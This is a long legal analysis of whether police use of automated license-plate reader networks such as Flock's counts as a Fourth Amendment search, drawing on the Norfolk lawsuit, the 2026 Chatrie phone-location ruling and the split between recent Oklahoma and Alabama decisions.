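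The lawyers reply that a phone that stays in one place adds nothing by reporting its location again. That is true of every report after the first. But police learn from the first report which area the person has stopped in. They lack that information when a driver turns off a main road and passes no more cameras.

### When cameras surround a place

Recording more locations doesn't always reveal more about a driver, although all these comparisons assume it does. A driver who commutes along a highway with ten cameras might produce 20 reads a day. Another who lives on a dead-end street with a camera at the entrance might produce two, one on the way out and one on the way back. Counting reads would suggest that the commuter loses ten times as much privacy, but the highway reads show only a commute, while the dead-end reads show when the house may be empty, how late the driver comes home and which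 nights the driver spends elsewhere.

Police can even learn where a car is from the absence of reads. If cameras cover every road out of a neighborhood and none has recorded a car leaving since it entered, police can infer that it is still inside.

In Commonwealth v. McCarthy (2020), police used four plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod, a peninsula with more than 200,000 residents, to follow a suspected drug dealer's trips on and off the Cape. Massachusetts's highest court held that this was not a search, because the reads showed when the suspect crossed but not where he went afterward. The court also accepted aggregation theory, saying that historical reads from enough cameras in enough places would invade a driver's privacy. It added that cameras near a home or a place of worship would reveal more than cameras on a highway.

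The four cameras nearly surrounded the Cape for cars but revealed little, because a driver who crossed a bridge could have gone to any of thousands of places. Four cameras around a single apartment complex would reveal much more. The size of the area between cameras and the number of places a driver might have stopped inside it therefore seem a better measure than the number of reads.

Norfolk covers 66 square miles, or 0.88 square miles for each cluster of cameras. The drivers' lawyers estimate that Verizon's cell-tower areas in the city average 0.4 square miles. The area per camera cluster is therefore about twice the average cell-tower area, a much smaller difference than a factor of 30 or 40. But this comparison makes the drivers' case look stronger than it is, because phone towers cover the whole city, while a car can often pass between camera clusters on side streets. A fifth of the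 simulated trips passed no camera.

The timing of visits narrows the possibilities further. If an area contains 200 shops, offices and houses, police learn very little from one visit. But a car that stays there from ten to noon every Sunday is probably at a church. Aggregation matters because police can infer this only from the repeated visits, even though cameras read the plate just twice a week.

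In another footnote, Davis accepted that a camera near a church could identify most of the people who attend it, but he answered that an ordinary police camera on a pole could too, and courts allow those without a warrant. In his view, revealing one intimate fact about a person is not enough to make the recording a search, because Carpenter and Beautiful Struggle concerned nearly all such facts together. On that reasoning, police could surround one mosque with plate readers without conducting a search, as long as they left most of the city unmonitored. Worshippers might still object under the First Amendment, which protects religion and association.

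Norfolk may have few tight rings of cameras of this kind. Only 16 of its cameras are in purely residential areas, and clusters confined to such areas produce less than 1% of the city's plate reads. A homeowners' association with a camera at its only gate comes much closer to surrounding a place.

### Rulings elsewhere and the Norfolk appeal

By September 2025, nearly two dozen federal courts had considered the argument and all had rejected it, according to the City of Norfolk. The networks in those cases included about 190 Flock cameras in Wichita, Kansas, about 300 readers in Illinois and an alleged 600 around Indianapolis. The main exception was Commonwealth v. Bell (2024), in which a Virginia trial judge held that police had needed a warrant. Other judges dismissed that decision as an outlier.

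Virginia's Court of Appeals considered Norfolk's network in Commonwealth v. Church in October 2025. It concluded that the city's 172 cameras were less intrusive than the phone towers in Carpenter or the planes over Baltimore, even when the city kept plate reads for 30 days. State court rulings on the Fourth Amendment don't bind federal courts, but Davis cited this one in support of his own.

United States v. Sturdivant, a 2025 decision from a federal court in Ohio, is more helpful to drivers than its result suggests. Police had used plate reads to infer part of a suspect's route. The judge held that this was not a search because the data was too sparse, leaving long stretches in which nobody knew where the car was. But the judge also wrote that plate reads can be more precise than phone records, because each one puts a car at an exact spot rather than somewhere in an area of several square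 miles. The judge expressed "serious doubt" about where the constitutional line falls, and Davis repeated the phrase. Crocker (2026) reports in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* that the case is now before the Sixth Circuit, where EFF and the ACLU filed a brief on November 9, 2026.

Most of these rulings came from criminal cases, in which the judge could see exactly which reads police had used against one suspect. That made the question easier to answer but also narrower, since a few reads that place a suspect's car near a robbery don't show much about what a month of reads would reveal about someone else. The Norfolk suit is unusual because it challenged the whole network.

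Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit on February 25, 2026, and filed their opening brief on April 13 (No. 26-1227). Besides their aggregation argument, they claim that "search" in 1791 meant a deliberate act of investigation. Under that definition, using the cameras would be a search no matter how few plate reads they made. Davis had rejected a version of this argument because Supreme Court precedent requires courts to use the Katz test.

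Outside groups filed briefs a week later. Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* asks the court to judge the network by its capabilities, and ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes another brief, filed jointly with EFF, about how police pool the data. The federal government had supported the city when the case was before Judge Davis.

No ruling in the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The delay may matter because the Fourth Circuit will have to consider Chatrie, which the Supreme Court decided after Davis ruled and the drivers filed their brief, and because trial judges have since disagreed about plate readers. In October, a judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a warrantless query, and in November, one in Alabama refused to do so, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026).

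## The Supreme Court's 2026 phone-location ruling and the split over plate readers

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain just two hours of a person's phone locations from Google. Nothing in the ruling concerns license plates, but in October a federal judge in Oklahoma relied on it to throw out evidence from a plate-reader query. In November, a federal judge in Alabama rejected the Oklahoma judge's reasoning.

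Judges had mostly sided with police on plate readers because the cameras record a car only now and then. After Chatrie, police can no longer assume that a small amount of location data is exempt from the Fourth Amendment. But they can now argue that plate readers differ from phones, because the majority stressed that phones follow people into their homes, which plate readers cannot do.

### A bank robbery and 19 phones

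In May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and video showed that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a cell phone, but police could not find out anything more. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time.

Google could answer because its Location History service tracked the phones of users who had turned the service on. It recorded each phone's location about every two minutes, to within 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

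Police drew a circle with a 150-meter radius around the credit union. Google first gave them the movements of 19 unnamed phones inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. It then gave them two hours of locations, including places outside the circle, for nine of those phones. Finally, it named the owners of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after.

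Detectives do much the same thing when they search a plate-reader database for cars that passed a burglary scene, pick out a few and look up where else they went. The main practical difference is that the Virginia police had to go through Google, while a detective with a Flock account doesn't have to persuade anyone. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion that the Virginia police had first sought further data and account details for all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

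The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court now considering Norfolk's cameras, split seven to seven on whether police had conducted a search. The U.S. Supreme Court settled only that question and sent the case back for the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, so Chatrie may still lose.

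Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, and John Roberts, Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson joined it. Neil Gorsuch agreed that police had conducted a search but gave a different reason. Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

The ruling came too late to change much at Google, which began storing Location History on users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Flock could hardly do the same, because it sells police access to a searchable central database.

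### Why two hours of data was enough

The government argued that obtaining two hours of a person's locations isn't a search because they reveal too little about that person. A single stop at a doctor's office, for example, doesn't show why the patient went. Norfolk had won with a similar argument about how little its cameras record.

Kagan replied that even a short record can expose something private, such as a visit to an abortion clinic. Police can also start with a place instead of a person, and see who came to the clinic, a gun show or a political rally.

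She also rejected the idea that Fourth Amendment protection begins only once an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In Katz, the phone-booth case, the FBI recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and the Court still held that it was a search.

Kagan's argument about the database police draw from is the one that matters most for plate readers. Google held a record of nearly everywhere a phone had been, and police could decide afterward which two hours they wanted. She thought this choice made the search more useful to police but no less intrusive, because their access to the whole record was what threatened privacy. She called that access a "virtual panopticon", after a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

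A footnote adds the practical objection that, if the first six hours were exempt, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., or whether state and federal investigators could each take six hours. Orin Kerr makes a similar complaint about aggregation theory.

Suppose a detective looks up a car for one afternoon and finds two reads. Before Chatrie, a judge would probably have decided whether this was a search by counting the reads, as judges did in many earlier rulings. Kagan wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", since officers can't know the results in advance. Her reasoning is hard to reconcile with those earlier rulings.

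But the Court had already decided in Carpenter that people have a protected interest in their phone locations, and it has never decided that for plate reads. A judge still has to decide whether a plate database as a whole reveals enough to deserve protection, and a network that doesn't track cars between cameras produces a much less complete record than Google's. Judge Davis's main question in Norfolk, whether the cameras capture nearly all of a person's movements, is still reasonable after Chatrie, but police can't avoid it by pointing out that they looked at only one day.

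### Public roads, homes and personal records

Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* stresses that *Chatrie* was not a plate-reader case and that Google tracked people continuously, including inside their homes. Both points are correct and have support in Kagan's opinion.

The government had cited Knotts, the beeper case. Kagan answered that the beeper was a simple device and that the justices in Knotts had reserved judgment on more powerful ones. She added that the police in Knotts had tracked the car only on public roads, a fact she called "crucial" to that decision. A phone, by contrast, goes with its owner into houses and doctors' offices. In another footnote, she denied that drawing a circle around a bank had turned Location History into a "public-movements-only technology".

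That phrase fairly describes a plate reader. Police can sometimes infer from the reads that a car stayed in a neighborhood overnight, but no roadside camera follows the driver into a home. A city can now tell a judge that the Supreme Court relied on the public-road distinction as recently as 2026.

The distinction can't decide every case about cars, though. Kagan also relied on Jones, in which five justices thought four weeks of GPS tracking invaded a driver's privacy, and she noted that they thought so even though the car had traveled in public. If driving on a public road ended all protection, those justices would have been wrong, and the Court would have needed another basis for both Carpenter and Chatrie. The public-road argument is therefore much stronger for a query covering one trip than for one covering a month.

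Kagan also reasoned that people treat Location History as a personal journal, which they can edit and consult to remember a restaurant. Police will probably use this reasoning, because drivers can't normally see their plate reads, let alone correct them, and the city owns the data. The resemblance to a journal made Chatrie's claim stronger than Carpenter's, but the Court protected the cell-tower records in Carpenter even though most phone users had never heard of them and would never have tried to retrieve them.

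The third-party doctrine, on which the government also relied, fits plate readers poorly. Google's users at least turned on Location History, whereas drivers give Flock nothing and must display a plate by law. *A can of spray paint is not an argument*, from the libertarian law firm Pacific Legal Foundation, goes further and argues that Flock acts as the government's agent when it runs cameras for a city, so the data it collects is collected by the government. That seems right for cameras a police department orders, but less so for a homeowners' association's camera. The argument establishes who is recording, but a court would still have to decide whether recording cars in public, or looking them up afterward, is a search.

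### What the other justices' opinions mean for drivers

Gorsuch would drop the reasonable-expectation test and ask whether police searched something that belonged to the person. He considered Location History Chatrie's property because Google's terms called it the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete it. A driver has none of those rights over a plate-reader record.

Gorsuch defined a search much as the Norfolk drivers' lawyers do, as looking through something to find something. But the lawyers would still have to show that police looked through something the drivers owned. The drivers own their cars, but the cameras photograph only the exterior. Gorsuch also asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two should invade their privacy when an officer could lawfully follow them for as long.

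Alito's dissent may be more useful to drivers than his vote suggests. To limit Carpenter, he listed three features of the phone records that had mattered there: they covered a long time, they were nearly complete, and customers had no real choice about creating them. He thought Chatrie's claim was weaker on all three. A driver challenging a month-long plate query could argue that it covered more than four times the seven days at issue in Carpenter's holding and that nobody can legally drive without displaying a plate, but would have trouble showing that the records were nearly complete.

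Barrett joined that part of the dissent and added in a short opinion that she did not object to Carpenter. She wrote that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data he had voluntarily disclosed about his public movements. Plate reads also concern public movements, but drivers don't voluntarily disclose them. Thomas joined only Alito's argument that the Court should not have decided the case, so his vote is little evidence of his views on plate readers, although he dissented in Carpenter.

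Alito also complained that under the majority's rule, police would need a warrant whenever technology unknown to "an earlier age" let them get location information easily. Plate readers would clearly fit that description. But a dissenting justice has an incentive to make a decision sound as broad as possible, and Kagan's statement of the holding covers only the location of cell phones.

If a plate-reader case reached the Court, the driver would probably need all five justices who signed Kagan's opinion. If one of them decided that a car differs too much from a phone, the driver would need Alito or Barrett to be troubled by the length of the record, or Gorsuch to accept a new argument about property.

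### The Oklahoma ruling

Within weeks of Chatrie, some legal scholars and opponents of the cameras predicted that it would affect plate readers, according to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*. A federal judge agreed three months later.

In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with a California plate and looked up the plate in Flock's national database. The search returned a month of plate reads, with more than 50 sightings in several states. He pulled over the driver, Melisa Kyle, searched Flock again and questioned her about where she had been. He then searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*).

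Judge Sara Hill threw out the drug evidence in United States v. Kyle on October 1. She held that Alaniz needed a warrant for the Flock query and had decided to search the car mainly because of what the query showed.

Accounts differ on what Alaniz had seen before he first looked up the plate. Smalley writes that Kyle had changed lanes without signaling. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Alaniz had witnessed no violation when he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. The difference matters little to the Fourth Amendment question. A missed turn signal can justify a traffic stop, but it gives an officer no reason to think that a month of someone's travels contains evidence of a crime.

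In response to the public-road argument, Hill wrote that phones also move through public places where anyone can see their owners, yet the Supreme Court had protected their locations. She accepted that Flock's cameras reveal less than phones do, but she was troubled that police could passively record everyone's whereabouts over a long period and then use the record for any purpose, whenever convenient. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes her as calling the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance".

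That language answers the question about "dragnet type" practices that the Supreme Court left open in Knotts. Hill found that Flock searches were "approaching" such a practice. The beeper in Knotts followed one suspect officers had already chosen, while Flock had recorded Kyle's car for weeks before Alaniz had heard of her. This is Kyle's best argument, because the justices gave the same reason for protecting phone records in Carpenter and Chatrie.

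Hill's reasoning about time was weaker. She objected to tracking "over an extended period", and a month clearly qualifies, but she did not say how short a query would have to be for police to run it without a warrant. Kagan had just refused to draw that kind of line for phones. Still, the Court ruled on seven days of phone data in Carpenter and did not rule on two hours until eight years later, so a trial judge can reasonably decide that a month is too long without saying whether a day would be.

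The size of Kyle's record was not unusual. Flock collects about 57 scans a month for every person in the country, so an officer who looked up an ordinary driver in the national database could expect to find a similar number. If Hill is right, the protection she recognized would cover most people who drive regularly.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that no court had previously required a warrant for any plate-reader search. The court in Commonwealth v. Bell had, although Flock Safety points out that Virginia's Court of Appeals later rejected that decision's reasoning. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, who represents the drivers suing Norfolk, said the factors in Chatrie fit plate readers "to a T" and predicted many more rulings like Hill's. He overstates the fit for the factors that concern homes and how often a location is recorded.

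### The Alabama ruling

A defendant in Alabama, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, soon made the same argument as Hill. The defendant asked Judge Bill Lewis to exclude everything police had obtained through a plate-reader query and any evidence it had led them to. Lewis refused in late November, writing that he did not find Hill persuasive, Sanders reports.

Lewis quoted Knotts for the rule that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in traveling from one place to another. In his view, Flock gives police a "snapshot" of a car only when it passes a camera, rather than watching anyone around the clock, and keeps a small amount of information.

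His reliance on Knotts is hard to reconcile with the later cases if police look up weeks of travel. The sentence he quoted describes a trip from one place to another, and in Jones five justices thought a month of such trips was different. Knotts fits much better if police only want to know whether a suspect drove along a certain highway on a certain night.

The point about snapshots is stronger. Google's record also consisted of separate points, but they were two minutes apart, while Kyle's sightings were about 14 hours apart on average. Police can guess what happened in a two-minute gap, but in 14 hours a driver could have gone almost anywhere, unless the cameras surround a place or the driver keeps to a routine.

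Lewis also objected that Hill was speculating when she warned that plate readers could grow into something like "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". He said a court "must rule on the facts as they are", not on what Flock might be able to do later. He took that wording almost verbatim from *United States v. Martin*, a 2024 decision in Virginia. Davis had quoted the same line in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (E.D. Va. 2026), but alongside a warning that the constitutional balance could change as cameras become more numerous and capable.

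The principle is sound, and Hill would have done better to leave out the drones. She didn't need them, because the deputy had already obtained a month of sightings from several states. A judge who rules on present facts also has to consider the present network, which covers far more than it did when earlier judges found the cameras too sparse.

The officers' reasons for their queries, which have nothing to do with aggregation, may have pushed the judges toward different conclusions. In Oklahoma, a deputy looked up a stranger because of an out-of-state plate. In Alabama, police were looking for someone suspected of a serious crime against a child. An officer's reason should affect whether a search is justified, not whether a query counts as a search. But a judge may find it easier to call a query a search when the officer had no good reason for it.

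### Fewer reads, different result

If the outcome depended on how much data police had, the Norfolk drivers should have had a better chance than Kyle, because their cars appeared more often and over a longer period.

| Case | Location records | Period | Average per day | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatrie, Google | About 60 | 2 hours | 720 | Yes |
| Norfolk, Schmidt | 475 | 134 days | 3.5 | No |
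| Norfolk, Arrington | 325 | 135 days | 2.4 | No |
| Kyle, Oklahoma | More than 50 | 1 month | 1.7 | Yes |
| Sturdivant, Ohio | At least 26 | 6 weeks | 0.6 | No |

Chatrie's two hours of phone data and Kyle's month of plate reads contained about the same number of locations. But 60 points in two hours trace a nearly continuous path, while 50 points in a month show a car in 50 places with long gaps between them. Supporters of a warrant rule therefore can't use the similar counts to show how much a plate query can reveal. However, a month of reads can show what two hours of phone data can't, such as where someone goes every Sunday.

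Davis and Hill also ruled on different questions. Davis had to decide whether one city's recording of cars was a search, while Hill ruled on a query that a deputy had run on a national network. An appeals court could therefore uphold both results by holding that a city may record cars without a warrant but police need one to retrieve a month of someone's travels from cameras across the country.

*United States v. Sturdivant* is a useful test of how much Chatrie has changed, because it was decided before Chatrie and the judge found it hard. In the case, which involved a police investigation of a series of robberies, Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "close and difficult". He ruled for the police on the facts before him but wrote that the day when plate readers amount to a dragnet "might well be on the horizon", according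 to an excerpt in *N.D.Ohio*, a post on a legal blog.

The 26 photographs in that case are a minimum, since the judge didn't know how many results the police searches had returned in total. Under Kagan's reasoning, that gap should matter less than it did, because a judge would look first at what the databases let police find out about any driver, and only then at what they learned about this one.

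### Are courts turning against the cameras?

Tokson thinks recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. The claim in his article's title that courts are striking down warrantless use overstates how far the law has changed. Hill excluded evidence from one prosecution. She did not order anyone to take down a camera or close a database, and no other judge has to follow her ruling.

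He wrote two weeks before the Alabama ruling, which makes his description of the trend look even more optimistic. Reason, which is sympathetic to critics of the cameras, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October and called their lawsuits "almost uniformly unsuccessful". The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network that relied on the state constitution. The dismissal shows that challengers cannot easily avoid the federal cases by turning to state constitutions, though it leaves open how Chatrie applies to plate readers.

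Counting rulings also has limits, because most of the decisions in favor of police came before June 2026, when judges could still assume that a short or patchy record fell below some threshold. The decisions since then are a better guide, and the two federal judges who examined the argument most directly disagreed with each other. Judges are also applying Chatrie to other kinds of bulk location data. In August, according to Smalley, a federal judge in Mississippi cited it in ruling against tower dumps, in which police obtain records of every phone that connected to a cell tower.

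Public opinion could matter too, because the Katz test depends partly on which expectations of privacy society accepts. Hill wrote that society already accepts an expectation of freedom from dragnet surveillance in public. Tokson notes that more than 80 cities have canceled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them. That is evidence of unease, but Flock alone has more than 5,000 police customers, which a city defending its cameras could cite as evidence that most places accept them.

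### The appeals

Flock expects the government to appeal Hill's ruling and win. A spokesperson said the ruling "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority", including other recent decisions in Oklahoma, according to Sanders. If those decisions involved similar queries, two drivers stopped by the same deputy could get different results depending on which judge heard their cases.

No appeal in Kyle had been reported by early December 2026. Federal prosecutors normally have 30 days to appeal an order that excludes evidence, so they may have appealed without attracting attention or decided to accept the loss. The government would have some reason to accept it, because Hill's decision binds no other judge, while a defeat in the Tenth Circuit would bind federal trial judges in Oklahoma and five other states.

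The Alabama defendant probably has to wait longer to appeal. Prosecutors can appeal before trial when a judge excludes evidence, but a defendant who fails to get evidence excluded usually has to be convicted first. The Alabama appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit.

The Norfolk and Sturdivant appeals are further along, in the Fourth and Sixth Circuits. The Fourth Circuit also has to finish Chatrie, so it will decide what makes a phone-location warrant valid while it considers whether Norfolk needs a warrant. If the Fourth Circuit rules for the drivers and another appeals court rules for the police, the Supreme Court will be much more likely to take a plate-reader case.

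## Which uses would need a warrant, and who can object

If appeals courts agree with Judge Hill that looking up a month of someone's travel is a search, they will still have to decide which other uses of plate readers need a warrant. Officers use the same network to spot one stolen car and to list every car that passed a street corner. Courts will also have to decide who can object when police don't get a warrant, because people can challenge only invasions of their own privacy.

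As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Chatrie, a warrant must be particular as well as based on probable cause. It must describe what officers may search in enough detail that the judge sets the limits, which for location records are mainly the area and the time period.

### Recording a car or looking it up

A court could treat either the recording of cars or the later query as the search. If recording is the search, police couldn't get a warrant for it, because a camera photographs thousands of drivers a day and no judge could find probable cause for all of them. A city would have to take the cameras down, discard most plate reads immediately, or persuade the court that recording everyone is reasonable without a warrant. If the query is the search, the city could keep the cameras, but officers would have to justify their queries.

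If courts require a warrant, they seem more likely to require it for querying the database than for collecting the data. The ruling in Hill concerned a deputy's query, and the Supreme Court's phone cases concerned police access to existing records. In a footnote to the Norfolk ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia noted that even the decision on Baltimore's aerial photographs concerned access to stored images rather than taking them. In the phone cases, however, private companies had made the records, so the justices had no reason to decide whether a government may build such a record itself.

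### An alert on a stolen car

Police almost certainly don't need a warrant to act on an alert for a stolen car, even without an emergency. Officers see only the plates that match the hot list, so they learn nothing about anyone else. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), the Supreme Court held that a chemical test that could reveal only whether a powder was cocaine did not invade any legitimate privacy interest. An alert is similar, provided the system doesn't keep the reads that don't match. The Court also wrote in Byrd v. United States (2018) that a car thief has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the stolen car.

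Alerts become harder to defend when police use them to follow a person. If an officer adds a suspected drug dealer's plate to the hot list and receives 50 alerts in a month, the officer has the same information that a query at the end of the month would provide. A court that required a warrant for the query could hardly exempt the alerts.

### One plate, for a month or an afternoon

Looking up one plate's movements over a month is the use most likely to need a warrant. The application would have to name the plate, the dates and the networks, and explain why police expect the reads to contain evidence. The deputy in Kyle, who had only an out-of-state plate to go on, could not have met those requirements.

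A series of crimes can justify a query covering more days. Sturdivant, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, involved ten robberies, and good evidence linking a car to several of them could support looking it up on all ten dates. That evidence would not automatically justify searching the weeks in between, although a judge might allow a few days before each robbery to see whether the driver had scouted the store.

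A query for one afternoon is a closer case. *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026), an article advising plate-reader companies, suggests that a more limited query could produce a different result from Kyle. An afternoon's query might return one read or none, and police may follow a car on a single public trip without a warrant. But in Chatrie, Justice Kagan refused to exempt short periods when police can pick them from a much larger record. If a plate database deserves protection when police ask for a month, her reasoning makes it hard to exempt an afternoon.

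Treating the two queries alike need not burden police much, because the afternoon query is easier to justify. If a witness notes the plate of a car speeding away from a robbery, police have probable cause to look up that car's records for that afternoon.

The reasoning in an earlier opinion against requiring a warrant is now much weaker. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Yang* (2020), a postal inspector searched the Vigilant database for a mail thief's vehicle and found one sighting. Judge Carlos Bea, writing separately, thought the inspector needed no warrant because one sighting revealed almost nothing about the driver's movements. Since *Chatrie*, the size of the result matters less. Bea also relied on the small number of entries in the database, an average of four per vehicle per year. Kyle's car was recorded more than 50 times in a month, about 150 times that rate.

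### Every car near a burglary

Police can also ask for every car that passed a camera within an hour of a burglary. These queries expose many more drivers but reveal much less about each one. The table uses Flock's national averages and assumes that 2% of passing vehicles are gray SUVs.

| Query | Reads returned | Reads of the suspect's car |
|---|---|---|
| One plate for a month | About 57 | All |
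| One plate for an afternoon | About 1 | All |
| Every car past one camera in an hour | About 230 | One or two at most |
| Every gray SUV past 100 cameras in a day | About 11,000 | A few at most |

An innocent driver in the burglary query loses very little privacy, since an officer standing on the corner could have written down the same plate. Under aggregation theory, the query may not be a search. If it is, a warrant is hard to write, because police have reason to suspect almost none of the 230 drivers.

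The parties in Chatrie disagree about whether that matters. The government argues that police need only probable cause to believe the database contains evidence of the crime. Chatrie compares the first stage of the warrant in his case, which covered every phone near the bank, to a general warrant, the open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to forbid. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took a view of geofence warrants similar to Chatrie's in United States v. Smith (2024). If courts there applied that rule to license-plate databases, no warrant could authorize the burglary query.

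The government's view seems better for plates, as long as the query is small and follows a real crime. Police who get a warrant for a shop's security video don't have to suspect every customer in it. But the warrant should control what officers do with the results. In Chatrie, Justice Jackson objected that the warrant let officers choose which phones to examine further but gave no criteria for choosing. That problem is worse with plates because police can look up a plate's registered owner immediately, while Google withheld names until the last stage. A judge could require officers to explain why a car stands out before they identify its owner or trace its other trips.

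The Fourth Circuit may soon provide guidance. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the geofence warrant in *Chatrie* too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). The court has since scheduled argument (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026).

### A search by description

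If police searched for a gray SUV without a plate number, the query itself would be the Fourth Amendment search, and whether a warrant could be particular enough would depend on the description. A search for "gray SUV" across a whole city for a day would include thousands of people. A search for "gray SUV with a roof rack and a dented left door" within two miles and 30 minutes of a shooting might return only one vehicle.

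Even with probable cause to run a query, police still need probable cause to arrest whoever it finds. In the San Diego case, a warrant limited to cameras near the scene would at least have excluded the red Alfa Romeo, which was five miles away.

### Cameras owned by neighborhoods and stores

In Norfolk, police can search the city's own 176 Flock cameras and another 43 that belong to private customers, so about a fifth of the Flock cameras they can search in the city are private.

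The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. A homeowners' association that records cars at its gate to protect its own homes doesn't conduct a Fourth Amendment search, however much it learns. The recording could count as the government's if the association were acting for the police. To decide that, courts consider how far officials encouraged the association and whether it had its own reasons to act. An association that installs a camera where detectives asked for it, at the city's expense, looks more like an agent of the police than one that buys a camera because of thefts.

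*Flock camera systems may face a constitutional reckoning*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that Flock acts for the state in Wichita, partly because the company has a city contract and uses public property. Neither reason applies to a camera that an association orders for its private gate.

Under the private-search rule, police also don't conduct a new search if they examine only what a private party has already examined. In Jacobsen, Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents, who could then inspect it without a warrant. A store manager who checks the camera after a theft can likewise give police the suspect's plate and photograph. The rule helps police much less when the store connects its camera to Flock's search network, because officers can then look through thousands of reads that nobody at the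 store has seen.

If a month of reads from city cameras deserves protection, a month of reads from private cameras probably does too. Police could argue that under the third-party doctrine drivers have no protection in records a store holds, but the Supreme Court has protected location records held by phone companies and Google, which are also private. Kagan wrote that police intrude when they "demand the information", whereas a store that joins the network offers it. That difference could matter, but it shouldn't matter much when an officer picks the plate and runs the query. If the private reads are protected, a warrant for them would need the same detail as one for the city's cameras, and the same emergencies would excuse not having one.

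### Would warrants slow police down?

The law already lets police search without a warrant in an emergency, which addresses their objection that a kidnapper can cross several counties while a detective applies for one. In Carpenter, the Court listed pursuit of a fleeing suspect, a threat of imminent harm and the imminent destruction of evidence as emergencies that can justify a search without a warrant. Kagan confirmed in a footnote that police can still run a geofence search without a warrant in an emergency. By the same reasoning, officers hunting a gunman could immediately search for his car by plate or description, or list every car that passed the scene. The exception ends with the emergency, so it would not let them look up his car's movements over the past month after they had arrested him.

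Whether an emergency excuses officers from getting a warrant depends on what they knew when they searched. In the Texas abortion case, a judge would look at what deputies knew when they ran the search, not at the sheriff's later account of a medical emergency. The automatic deletion of reads is also a weak excuse for skipping a warrant, because a department could save the reads without examining them while it applied for one.

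Many queries aren't urgent. The Virginia police in Chatrie applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery. The postal inspector in Yang ran his query four days after a surveillance camera recorded the plate, when he had good evidence that the driver was stealing mail. He could have applied for a warrant in that time, and he later got one to search the man's home. When police are in a hurry, electronic applications help. In Riley v. California (2014), the Supreme Court cited a place where judges had emailed warrants back in less than 15 minutes.

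The number of queries is a better objection to a warrant rule than their speed. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. If each of Flock's roughly 140,000 monthly users ran one historical query a month, the total would be about 1.7 million a year, or 150 times Google's. Officers run many of those queries early in a case to find leads, before they have probable cause, so they would never take them to a judge. A warrant rule would therefore leave some crimes unsolved, though nobody has measured how many.

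### Defendants and the good-faith exception

A defendant can object by asking the court to suppress the plate reads. Suppression excludes them from the trial, and often also excludes the evidence they led police to, which lawyers call "fruit of the poisonous tree". In Texas, a convicted felon connected to five armed robberies has challenged the constitutionality of police using Flock cameras to track him (Jones, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*). His appeal, United States v. Brownlee, is before the Fifth Circuit.

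Even if a defendant shows that a search was unlawful, a judge may admit the evidence under the good-faith exception if the officers reasonably believed the search was lawful. The Supreme Court created the exception in United States v. Leon (1984) for officers who rely on a defective warrant, and extended it in Davis v. United States (2011) to officers who follow binding court decisions. Most of the Fourth Circuit judges who thought police had searched Chatrie's records also thought the exception applied.

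Officers who ran plate queries without a warrant have a weaker claim, because they had no judge's approval to rely on. They can argue that nearly every court had allowed such queries, but most of those decisions came from trial judges, who don't bind other courts. Officers in Virginia could also cite the state appeals court's 2025 ruling on Norfolk's cameras. The exception will matter most in the first cases after a change in the law, because once an appeals court requires warrants, officers in its area can't reasonably claim they didn't know they needed one.

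Hill excluded the evidence in Kyle despite the earlier rulings. She had also found that the deputy improperly prolonged the traffic stop, according to MacLean and Zwillinger. An appeals court might therefore be able to uphold the exclusion without ruling on plate readers.

### Rented and borrowed cars

Jay Yang, the mail thief, never got a decision on whether the postal inspector had conducted a search. He was driving a rented GMC Yukon that was due back at 10:48 a.m. on April 5, 2016. A camera on a repossession vehicle photographed it parked inside a gated condominium complex at 11:24 that night. Eight days later, the inspector looked up the plate, went to the complex and found the Yukon and Yang.

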